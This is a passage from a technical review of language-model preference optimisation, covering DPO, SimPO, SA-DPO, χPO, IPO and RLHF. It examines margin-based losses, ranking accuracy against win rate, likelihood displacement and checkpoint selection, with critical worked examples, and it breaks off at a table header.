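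Mohri and Zhong propose a margin as a remedy, meaning a minimum gap between the scores of two responses. If every model in the class had to separate every pair by at least γ in log-ratio, DPO's lost accuracy would be at most its excess loss divided by βγ, apart from terms for the limits of the class. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, an excess loss of 0.02 would add at most 0.04 to the bound on lost accuracy.

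Neural networks cannot satisfy such a rule if prompts vary continuously. If a network scores y higher on one prompt and y′ higher on another, the score difference must pass through zero somewhere in between. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss, replacing φ(u) with φ(u − γ). A correctly ordered pair then still has a substantial loss until its scores differ by more than γ.

SimPO, a method from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), already used such a margin. Its score, as Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, writes it, is the log-probability divided by the response length |y|, with no reference model. With the margin, the loss on a pair is

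−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Ranking consistency for this loss concerns the order of responses by average log-probability per token, whereas the probability of generating a response depends on its total log-probability. A 200-token response averaging −0.9 per token ranks above a 100-token response averaging −1, but their totals are −180 and −100, so the model is far less likely to generate the first.

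A fixed margin demands the same separation for near-synonyms as for a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) keeps DPO's score and scales the margin by the distance d between the two responses:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − τ · d(y_w, y_l) )

The distance between two responses can come from text embeddings, the number of edits that turn one into the other, or the difference in their scores under a stronger reward model. Embeddings and edit counts would give a small margin to a program and a copy with one fatal typo, even though a clear separation matters for such a pair. Reward-model scores would avoid this problem if the model scored the broken copy much lower.

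Neither margin removes the bad case in the negative theorem. The guarantee for the shifted loss has an extra term that measures how badly the class of models fails to meet the margin. For the equal-scores model on the single pair, the excess loss and this term add up to an error bound of exactly 1, whatever the margin. Mohri and Zhong's claim that a margin is "necessary and sufficient" for consistency is therefore justified only for the hard margin, which neural networks cannot satisfy, so support for the soft margin has to come from experiments.

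### Margins that exceed a model's capacity

A misordered pair has a shifted loss of at least φ(−γ), so the share of misordered pairs is at most the average shifted loss divided by φ(−γ). Now suppose a model can separate two responses by at most K, and does so in the right direction on every pair. Its true ordering error is zero, but the bound is

φ(K − γ) / φ(−γ)

Mohri and Zhong use this ratio to compare losses, and they favour heavier-tailed ones, such as the squared or cubed hinge loss, which grow faster than linearly on badly misordered pairs. The values below are for K = 2 and β = 1.

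| Loss | Bound with no added margin | Margin of 3 | Margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

When the margin exceeds what the model can satisfy, the cubic hinge has the lowest of the four bounds, but all four get worse as the margin grows. Mohri and Zhong describe the ratio for the polynomial losses as falling to zero at large margins, whereas their formula for the k-th power, (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k, rises towards one.

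A margin can still improve the bound when training stops far from the best reachable loss. With the logistic loss, K = 2 and a remaining excess loss of 0.5, adding a margin of 1 lowers the bound from 0.90 to 0.62, but with an excess of 0.02, the same margin raises it from 0.21 to 0.25.

Mohri and Zhong tested these losses on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a small LoRA to limit capacity and a margin of 1. Final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's loss, 94.5% with IPO's and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. Human labels in such data conflict too often for 99.7% to be plausible on new pairs, so this figure probably measures fit to the training pairs. Faster training may also explain part of the gap, since at equal scores the cubic hinge has a slope about 16 times that of the logistic loss.

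Fitting every label is a questionable goal when some labels are wrong. If a mislabelled pair has a score difference of −5 and the margin is 1, its logistic loss is 6, with a slope of about 1, while its cubic hinge loss is 343, with a slope of 147. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the logistic loss with the squared error of the implied preference probability, which cannot exceed 1, to protect training from corrupted labels.

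### What the experiments with SA-DPO found

Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller one. They set SA-DPO's average margin to 0.7, the same as SimPO's margin, and split the test pairs at the median embedding distance. The table gives mean ranking accuracy over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
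|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| Argilla, distinct responses | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Argilla, similar responses | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.746 |

The gains over DPO are consistent, and most are one to three percentage points. The comparison with SimPO doesn't isolate the benefit of scaling the margin, because SimPO also uses a different score. DPO with a fixed margin would have been a better control.

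A separate test on 100 near-identical pairs undermines the proposed explanation. DPO's loss stalled at 0.170, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to SA-DPO relaxing the margin for synonyms, but standard DPO has no margin to relax. SA-DPO's loss is also at least as high as DPO's for any given score gap, so its lower final loss means that it pushed the synonyms further apart, which the method is supposed to prevent.

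Only one test involved generated responses. The Qwen models trained with SA-DPO and with DPO answered 200 held-out prompts in the style of MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. PairRM, a small model trained to compare responses, chose SA-DPO's answer over DPO's 58.5% of the time. The 95% interval, counting only sampling error, is roughly 52% to 65%, so SA-DPO probably has an advantage under this judge. The test did not include SimPO.

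### From pairs in the data to the model's own responses

Ranking guarantees imply little about win rate for two reasons. The first is that ranking accuracy does not measure how far the model has moved. In the three-response example, changing the probabilities from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.1001, 0.5 and 0.3999 gives DPO the highest possible preference accuracy, but raises the model's win rate only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

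The other reason is that the guarantees average errors over pairs from the data, while win rate averages over the model's own samples. A simple bridge between the two is a limit on how much more often the model gives any response than the data does. Suppose the data and the anchor have the same distribution μ, and π(y|x) ≤ C · μ(y|x) for every response. Let e(y, y′) be the size of a preference model's error on a pair. Then, for each prompt,

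Σ π(y) μ(y′) e(y, y′) ≤ C · Σ μ(y) μ(y′) e(y, y′)

The average error on the model's comparisons with the anchor is at most C times the average error on the data. If both responses come from the model, as in self-play, the factor is C².

The excess loss therefore limits the error in the estimated win rate. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess logistic loss of 0.02 means an average error of at most 0.1 in the preference probabilities. A win rate estimated from those probabilities can then be wrong by up to 0.1 · C. At C = 2 that is 20 percentage points. At C = 10, the value for always answering a in the example, it is 100 points, so the bound is useless. C becomes very large for long texts. If a model raises the probability of each token by 1%, a 1,000-token response becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

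The maximum ratio is often too pessimistic, because a response with a huge ratio may still be rare. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality replaces C with an average:

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(average squared error under μ)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average over μ of (π/μ − 1)². A KL penalty does not control this quantity well. Suppose a model gives one response 1% of the time, although the reference model gives it once in a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

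Huang and colleagues designed chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) in 2024 to control this divergence without leaving DPO's simple format. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, χPO keeps the logistic loss on pairs and changes one function. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses u + log u:

−log σ( β [ u_w + log u_w − u_l − log u_l ] )

At χPO's solution, β(u + log u) equals the response's reward minus a constant for the prompt, where u is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. When u is large, the linear term dominates, so u grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, as it does in DPO. If the reward exceeds the constant by 10β, DPO makes the response about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, and χPO about 8 times. When u is small, the logarithm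 dominates, so χPO can still make bad responses very rare.

When training picks the policy with the highest estimated score, that policy falls short of a better one by at most the sum of the estimation errors for the two policies. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will pick, so DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy it might pick. In χPO, the penalty limits the error for the chosen policy. Zhou and colleagues report that χPO's guarantee depends only on how well the data covers the policy used for comparison. This guarantee is for average reward under the Bradley-Terry assumption, not for win rate.

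The same caution also makes it harder to raise the probability of rare good responses. Raising a response's probability from 0.1% to 50% requires a ratio of 500. DPO's solution reaches this ratio when the reward exceeds the prompt's constant by 6.2β, whereas χPO's requires an excess of 506β. A developer can lower β to allow the change, but this also weakens the protection against errors. Collecting new labels on the model's own responses brings C back towards 1 without keeping the model near its starting point.

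## How closely loss and win rate move together in training runs

Two studies from 2024 measured loss and win rate together as real models trained. The models are now outdated, but the measurements still describe how these losses behave.

### Loss and ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed DPO training of GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three runs for each model. The experimenters checked whether the model gave the preferred response more probability than the rejected one on 1,000 training pairs. In the main Pythia run, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mainly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ordered correctly. The other models behaved similarly.

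The form of the DPO loss explains this. Write c for log( π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ), which is positive when the reference model makes the loser more likely. The loss on the pair is then

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) + βc )

The trained model orders the pair correctly only if this loss is at most −log σ(βc), its value when the two responses are equally likely. With β = 0.1, the maximum losses are as follows.

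| How many times likelier the loser is under the reference model | Loss needed to correct the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.585 |
| 1,000 | 0.406 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.224 |
| 10^20 | 0.010 |

Ratios as large as 10^20 are ordinary for text. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, a response with 46 extra tokens is about 10^20 times less likely. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so many "wrong" orderings reflect length rather than a misjudgement of quality. On 1,000 test pairs from the Anthropic data, 14 open models had ranking accuracies of 45.5% to 46.7%, which is below chance. Averaging log-probability per token raised them to between 49.5% and 52.9%.

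DPO hardly changed ranking accuracy, which went from 46.2% to 46.5% for Zephyr 7B and from 46.7% to 46.1% for Tulu 2 7B. The study also used pairs that four people had each rated to estimate the ranking accuracy that perfectly trained models would reach. The median estimates were 93% to 99%, while the actual models scored 40% to 42%.

Part of that gap arises because the estimate assigns odds of about 1,000 to 1 to a unanimous vote of four raters. Four raters would still agree 41% of the time if the true preference were only 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. At beta = 0.1, the optimum raises the preference odds to the tenth power, so odds of 1,000 to 1 multiply the winner's relative probability by 10^30, while odds of 4 to 1 multiply it by about a million. The estimate therefore implies that training could reverse almost any ordering.

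### When win rate turns down

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured win rate against the reference model during DPO training of Pythia-2.8B, using AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge to compare 500 responses at each checkpoint. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept declining, so ordinary overfitting, in which test loss rises, cannot explain the drop.

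The study plots this pattern but gives no correlation coefficient. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points. The early agreement between loss and win rate resembles what is guaranteed for a first DPO step, but that guarantee does not cover Anthropic's pairs, which came from other models.

In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a factor γ between 0 and 2. At γ = 0 the term disappears, so the loss on a pair falls below 0.693 only if the model ranks the pair correctly. At γ = 1 the loss is standard DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when γ was 1.25 or more, which gives the reference model more influence than in standard DPO. They suspect that widening the gap between winners and losers too far damages the model's pre-trained ability to generate text.

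*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration at seven strengths of KL penalty (beta). GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the data set. As KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rate first rose and then fell. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with weak KL penalties usually did best after a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. With IPO the largest model showed little or no decline, but IPO also kept models closer to the reference at a given beta.

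This study used preference accuracy, which compares log-ratios, rather than ranking accuracy. With DPO and sequence likelihood calibration, preference accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, preference accuracy and win rate had no discernible relation.

The loss tracked win rate no better than preference accuracy did, but pooling runs with different betas can hide a relation that exists within each run. If the log-ratios of two responses differ by 10, the DPO loss is 0.313 at beta = 0.1 and 0.644 at beta = 0.01, so two identical models can have very different losses. Preference accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference, so the result for accuracy is stronger evidence.

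KL divergence tracked win rate much better. The researchers borrowed a curve from earlier work on RLHF:

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is the quality of the model (here measured by win rate), and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. This supports monitoring the distance from the reference model during training. But developers need some win-rate measurements to fit the curve, so the KL divergence alone cannot tell them when to stop.

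Length may account for some of the decline in win rate. Response length explained much more of the variation in the log-ratios in the smallest models than in larger ones. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence, but win rate still eventually fell.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probabilities of winners and losers often fall together, a pattern known as likelihood displacement. This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, give an example with beta = 1 and labels treated as correct ten times out of eleven. The reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01. The loss is then lowest whenever the winner is 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet that condition,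 but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, which make the winner 20 times less likely than it was under the reference model. (The paper prints 0.0002 instead of 0.00005, which would make the ratio 5.)

The loss therefore permits both probabilities to fall, but it does not force them to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain when they actually do. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. A small training step moves the parameters in the direction

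d_w · g_w − d_l · g_l

where d_w and d_l are positive weights that depend on the loss. To first order, the log-probabilities then change in proportion to

winner: d_w ‖g_w‖² − d_l ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

loser: d_w ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − d_l ‖g_l‖²

The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is usually positive, because two answers to the same prompt share words and structure. Lowering the loser's probability then also lowers the winner's. DPO gives the two gradients equal weight. Suppose both weights are 1, g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8. The winner's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the loser's by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The gap between them grows by 1.8, so the loss falls even though both responses have become less likely.

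A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is not always harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains that developers often create the reference model by SFT on preferred responses, so these responses look roughly like samples from it. Over samples from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the trained model π differs from π_ref. In the study's runs, win rate rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after their likelihood had dropped further.

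The three-response example shows the same thing exactly. When both responses in each pair come from the starting model, moving from that model to the optimum for plain win rate at beta = 0.1 lowers the average log-probability of the winners by 1.22 and that of the losers by 1.92. The winners become less likely because most of them are b or c, which often won only because they were paired with each other. The optimal model shifts that probability to a, which is better than both. A drop in the winners' likelihood is harmful when the probability goes to worse responses instead.

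### Repairs that protect the winner

DPO-Positive (2024) directly penalises the model when a winner becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) addresses the same problem by adding an SFT term on the winner. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, CPO sometimes overcorrected and made losers more likely as well.

Asadi and colleagues instead restrict how the two probabilities can move together. For an increasing function φ, they require

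φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x))

The right-hand side is fixed, so if one probability falls, the other has to rise. When φ is the logarithm, the product of the two probabilities stays constant. In one example, the product is 0.0002 and the required ratio is 20, so the winner's probability must be 0.063 and the loser's 0.0032. In practice, the loss includes the size of any violation of the constraint as a penalty.

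The penalty has to be soft if a prompt has several recorded responses. If the data contains all three pairs from responses a, b and c, the constraint gives three equations for three unknown probabilities, and the only solution is the reference model. A strict constraint would therefore prevent all learning on that prompt. One pair per prompt avoids this conflict, but the constraint still raises the probability of every recorded winner, including mediocre ones. Asadi and colleagues report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, using two data sets and models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their main result measures quality on a benchmark, so it does not show how much win rate rose against a fixed anchor.

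Chen and colleagues change the update rather than the loss. From the two expressions for the log-probabilities, they derive the range of d_w/d_l in which the losing response becomes less likely and the winning response does not. If ρ is the cosine between the gradients, the range runs from ρ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ to ‖g_l‖/(ρ‖g_w‖). In the numerical example, the range is 1.6 to 2.5, and DPO's ratio of 1 is below it.

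The paper's method, reward calibration, sets the ratio of the winner's weight to the loser's to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is 2 in the example. It multiplies the winner's weight by √2 and divides the loser's by √2. The winner's log-probability rises by 0.28 and the loser's falls by 0.57. The gap grows by 0.85 instead of 1.8, so keeping the winner's log-probability from falling slows the separation of the pair. The rescaled update is no longer the gradient of the DPO loss, so guarantees about DPO's minimum may not apply.

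Chen and colleagues measured win rate in one experiment. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as judge and a correction for response length, Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO won 70.56% of comparisons. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, it won 70.12%. Calibrating a different loss, which already treats winners and losers separately, gave 51.43%. The paper describes the opponents only as "baselines". If each opponent was the same model trained without calibration, 50% would mean no improvement, and the gain for DPO would be about 20 percentage points.

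The rest of Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Calibration raised the average score of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 24.26 to 36.44, but the uncalibrated run had evidently failed. It scored 22.70 on ARC, a set of science questions, while most of the other methods scored about 60. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked, calibration raised the average by only 0.48. Calibration therefore seems most useful for preventing failed runs. Chen and colleagues describe keeping the preferred response's likelihood up as a reasonable aim that is not always optimal.

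### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers often keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In the Pythia-2.8B run from 2024, win rate started to fall before validation loss reached its minimum, so an earlier checkpoint would have had a higher win rate. Tuning other settings by validation metrics can also give poor results.

In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained four models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They chose settings by preference accuracy on validation pairs, which was always highest at beta = 0.01. They then trained with three values of beta for five passes through the data (epochs) and measured win rate against each starting model. Two language models judged answers to 805 questions, with a correction for length.

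Choosing beta by validation preference accuracy alone found the setting with the best win rate for some models but not others. This method would have selected beta = 0.01, which gave DPO its highest win rates on the 360-million and 8-billion-parameter models. On the 1-billion-parameter model, however, win rate against the starting model fell from 44.7% to 11.8% during training at that setting, while beta = 0.05 ended at 51.4%.

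Najafi and Fyshe compared DPO with a method of their own, MMPO, which they derive from maximum marginal likelihood. Their published code minimises

−log( exp(s_w) + exp(s_l) ) − log σ( s_w − s_l )

where s_w is the winner's log-probability plus a number computed from the reference model, and s_l is the same for the loser. But σ(s_w − s_l) equals exp(s_w) / ( exp(s_w) + exp(s_l) ), so the two terms add up to exactly −s_w. The loser cancels, and what remains is SFT on preferred responses plus a constant. Beta enters only through the constant, so it has no effect on the gradient.

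Beta could not have affected MMPO's win rates, which explains why they were so stable across values of beta. The paper presents this stability as one of MMPO's main advantages. In effect, the experiment compares DPO with SFT on preferred responses. On the 1-billion-parameter model, MMPO's win rates after five epochs ranged from 51% to 54%, which gives a rough idea of the noise between runs.

The table compares two ways of choosing among each method's checkpoints: by accuracy on ten tests of general ability, and by win rate.

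| Model and method | Win rate at best general accuracy | Best win rate | General accuracy lost by choosing on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M, DPO | 6.2% | 16.3% | 0.3 points |
| SmolLM2 135M, MMPO | 61.9% | 68.1% | 0.4 points |
| SmolLM2 360M, DPO | 57.1% | 71.8% | 1.6 points |
| SmolLM2 360M, MMPO | 66.5% | 67.5% | 0.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | 46.6% | 51.5% | 3.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMPO | 64.0% | 67.3% | 2.8 points |
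| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 64.0% | 64.5% | 1.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B, MMPO | 57.1% | 63.4% | 1.6 points |

Selecting by general accuracy and selecting by win rate led to different checkpoints in every row, so developers who care about both need to measure each one. For DPO on the 360-million-parameter model, selecting by general accuracy lowered win rate by almost 15 points compared with selecting by win rate. On the largest model, the difference was half a point.

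The best win rates are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of 15 checkpoints' win rates on the same 805 questions used for the final score. With that many questions, the standard error of a win rate is up to 1.8 points. If 15 equally good checkpoints had independent errors of that size, the best would look about three points better than it was. The errors are probably correlated, since every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the real inflation should be smaller. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its win rate on another removes this bias.

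Validation loss can still be a useful guide in other kinds of training. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions with search tools. For the three versions tested at several checkpoints, validation loss was lowest at step 600. One version was also most accurate there, and the other two were most accurate at the final step, 1,396. Choosing step 600 for all three would have lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 points, well within the sampling error, although the paper concludes that loss and accuracy diverge. Keeping the final checkpoint of the first version would have lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points. These results concern task accuracy under SFT, so they don't show that loss is a safe guide to win rate under DPO.

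Selecting checkpoints by win rate takes more work than selecting by loss. To detect a three-point difference between two checkpoints at two standard errors, a developer may need about 2,200 prompts for each, or fewer if both answer the same prompts and their results are correlated. A sensible compromise is to use loss and KL divergence to discard diverged runs, then compare win rates among the remaining checkpoints, including early ones.

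### Agreement within a run and between methods

Even a perfect correlation between loss and win rate within each run would not show that the loss can rank methods. Suppose one method's loss falls from 0.65 to 0.55 as its win rate rises from 55% to 60%, while another's loss falls from 0.60 to 0.45 as its win rate rises from 50% to 55%. Win rate rises as loss falls in both runs, but the method with the lower final loss has the lower win rate. A correlation can also appear across a whole set of models but not within groups of similar ones. In the 2024 summarisation study, differences in model size produced such a correlation for IPO, which was absent among models of the same size.

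Different methods also measure loss on different scales. A fair test would compute several losses on the same checkpoints, with the same pairs and the same beta, and compare how well each predicts win rate. The summarisation study plotted each loss only for models trained with that loss, so it cannot show whether IPO's loss would have predicted the DPO models' win rate better than DPO's own loss.

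## Controlled comparisons of surrogate and direct methods

A fair comparison of training methods gives each one the same data, starting model and judge. Zhang and Ranganath ran such a comparison with small models, and the results did not follow their theory. SFT on preferred responses reached roughly the win rate of its theoretical solution. RLHF's theoretical solution has a higher win rate, but RLHF fell well short of it in practice.

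### An experiment with a known judge

Zhang and Ranganath used Pythia-2.8B and two public datasets, OpenAssistant (OASST) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). They trained a starting model for each dataset on all its responses, both preferred and rejected. They then trained a judge, used it to relabel every pair, and later scored the results with it. They call this judge the oracle because its preferences are correct by definition within the experiment. They made those preferences more decisive by multiplying the judge's log-odds by five, which turns a 60% preference into 88% and a 90% preference into 99.998%.

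The direct methods all had a KL penalty and all used PPO. They differed in three ways:

- the transform h was the identity (plain win rate), the logit or the logarithm
- beta was 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001
- the preference model was the oracle, a pairwise judge trained on the oracle's labels, or a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same labels

The two learned models agreed with the oracle on 80% to 85% of pairs. Standard RLHF combines the logit with the reward model. Zhang and Ranganath tested 72 settings across two datasets and scored each on 100 test prompts.

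For OASST, they also predicted the win rate of each method's exact solution by reweighting the starting model's responses. SFT matched its prediction, and so did DPO when the KL penalty was strong. DPO with a weak penalty fell short, as did RLHF. The win rates predicted for weak penalties are very hard to reach, though. In the three-response example, the RLHF solution at beta = 0.1 has almost the maximum win rate, which requires the model to give response a almost every time. RLHF's best result on OASST was 66.7%, about the same as the theoretical ceiling for one round of SFT on preferred responses.

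The table averages the published win rates over the four values of beta.

| Preference model | HH, plain | HH, logit | HH, log | OASST, plain | OASST, logit | OASST, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pairwise judge | 62.3% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 57.3% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
| Learned reward model | 63.0% | 64.6% | 40.1% | 54.7% | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| Oracle | 61.3% | 49.0% | 44.7% | 59.3% | 48.4% | 58.9% |

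In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model's win rate was below 50%, lower than the starting model's. Averaged over all transforms, training with a perfect preference model (the oracle) gave the lowest win rate on both datasets, 51.7% on HH and 55.6% on OASST, compared with 55.9% to 59.3% with learned preference models.

Most of the oracle's deficit comes from the logit. With plain win rate as the reward, the oracle did about as well as the learned models on HH and better on OASST. The sharpening may be responsible. A preference of 99.998% has log-odds of 11, so a few lopsided pairs can dominate a batch, whereas plain win rate never gives a response a reward above 1.

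RLHF also had an advantage over the oracle version because a reward model lets training drop the noisy opponent term. This doesn't explain the difference in results, since the reward model version still beat the oracle in seven of eight settings when Zhang and Ranganath kept that term.

### Is optimisation the bottleneck?

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well an objective is optimised matters more than which objective is chosen. Across the direct methods, a lower training loss went with a higher test win rate (p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵ in a Spearman rank correlation test). Neither the choice of preference model (p = 0.968) nor beta (p = 0.133) predicted win rate. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which compare whole distributions, found no significant difference between any pair of transforms (p ≥ 0.54).

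The experiment gives good evidence that some runs failed to train properly. One run with the oracle and the log transform scored 35.0% on HH, compared with 50% for the starting model, and the gap is far larger than the published uncertainty of 1.7 points. Errors in the preference model cannot explain this, because the oracle makes none. The objective is also an unlikely cause, because if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, its exact solution favours better responses and has a win rate of at least 50%.

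The statistical evidence that the other choices hardly matter is weaker. Over 72 runs, a rank correlation of only about 0.45 is enough to give a p-value as small as 8.27 × 10⁻⁵, and it would account for about a fifth of the variation in win-rate rank. The losses also have different scales, as Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge. Leaving the KL penalty aside, minus the win rate lies between −1 and 0, while minus the average logarithm is never negative. On HH, the log transform also had the lowest average win rate. Pooling the transforms could therefore produce a correlation even if loss did not predict win rate within any of them.

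The test for beta does not rule out an effect either, because it uses a rank correlation, which is poor at detecting a relation that rises and then falls. Average win rate over both datasets was 56.5% at beta = 0.001, 56.2% at 0.01, 59.8% at 0.1 and 53.1% at 1.

The published figures do not support the result for transforms. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the 24 win rates for each transform gives p = 0.012 for plain win rate against the logarithm. However, three different plain win-rate settings on HH have the same entry, 69.94 (0.99). Separate runs would rarely agree to four digits, so this may be a copying error, or the models may have collapsed to the same responses. Without these three entries, p is about 0.05.

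Several features of the training could also have held the direct methods back:

- Zhang and Ranganath used a single PPO implementation with mostly default settings.
- They chose PPO's learning rate on OASST alone, and the best of the three values tried was the highest, so a higher one might have worked better.
- They kept the PPO checkpoint with the lowest policy loss. That loss compares the updated model with the one that generated the batch, so it does not track win rate over a whole run.
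- They do not state how many random seeds they used, though they recommend several for direct methods.

DPO was also at a disadvantage, because its checkpoints were chosen for the lowest validation loss, which Zhang and Ranganath themselves advise against. The optimisation problem is real in this set-up, but one implementation on one small model cannot show that it is inherent in direct training. The 19-point gap between one pair of RLHF runs with and without the opponent term supports Zhang and Ranganath's explanation better than the correlation does, because the two versions have the same solution and differ only in gradient noise.

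Zhang and Ranganath rank RLHF first, DPO second and SFT last by their objectives, but the order reverses when they rank the methods by ease of optimisation. SFT and DPO train on fixed examples, though DPO can make the preferred responses less likely, while RLHF relies on good responses appearing among the model's own samples. A method with a modest optimal solution can therefore outperform one with an excellent optimal solution that training doesn't come close to reaching. Zhang and Ranganath recommend developing both better surrogates and better optimisers.

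### Fresh pairs for a surrogate loss

Online versions of DPO and IPO keep the surrogate loss but train on newly generated responses instead of a fixed dataset. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey, describes one such procedure, online AI feedback, introduced by Guo and colleagues. At each step, the current model generates two responses to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss on that pair is used to update the current model. The IPO loss or a hinge loss can replace the DPO loss.

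These methods treat the sampled responses as fixed when they calculate the gradient. If ℓ is the loss on a pair, the full gradient of its average has two terms:

∇E[ ℓ ] = E[ ∇ℓ ] + E[ ℓ · ∇log π(y, y′) ]

Online DPO and online IPO use only the first term. The second would train the model to generate pairs with a low loss, which are pairs whose winner is easy to predict. In the three-response example with beta = 1 and both responses drawn from the model, always answering a gives a DPO loss of 0.693, because every pair contains the same response twice. Answering a half the time and c half the time lowers the loss to 0.506, even though the win rate drops from 0.872 to 0.640. Leaving out the second term removes this incentive to generate bad answers for contrast.

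For IPO, what remains is a direct method. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proved that online IPO has the same expected update as self-play on win rate with a KL penalty. To see why, take a pair y, y′ in which y wins with probability P, and write D for s(y) − s(y′), where s is again the log-ratio to the reference model. The expected IPO loss on the pair is, up to a constant,

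D² − (2P − 1) · D/β

The next step is to differentiate and average over pairs from the current model. Swapping y and y′ leaves the average unchanged, and the average of ∇log π is zero. The update therefore points in the direction

E[ ( q(y) − β s(y) ) ∇log π(y) ]

where q(y) is now the chance that y beats a response from the current model. This is the policy gradient of win rate against a frozen copy of the model, with the usual penalty. The value of the IPO loss still does not measure win rate, but following its online gradient optimises win rate directly.

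The same calculation for online DPO gives

E[ ( P − P_π ) ∇log π(y) ]

where P_π is the preference that the model implies. A response becomes more likely if it wins more often than the model's log-ratios predict. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption the update is zero at the RLHF solution, but in general it does not follow the gradient of plain win rate. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, one of which wins 90% of the time. With beta = 1, online DPO stops when the better response has a probability of 0.90, and online IPO when it has a probability of 0.60.

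Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on summarisation, using a policy with 770 million parameters. Five methods took their training signal from a preference model with 3 billion parameters, and the sixth, ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), took it from a reward model of the same size. PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared the summaries. The win rates below are averages over three seeds for each method, with 2,000 prompts per comparison.

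| Method | Win rate against RL | Win rate against online DPO |
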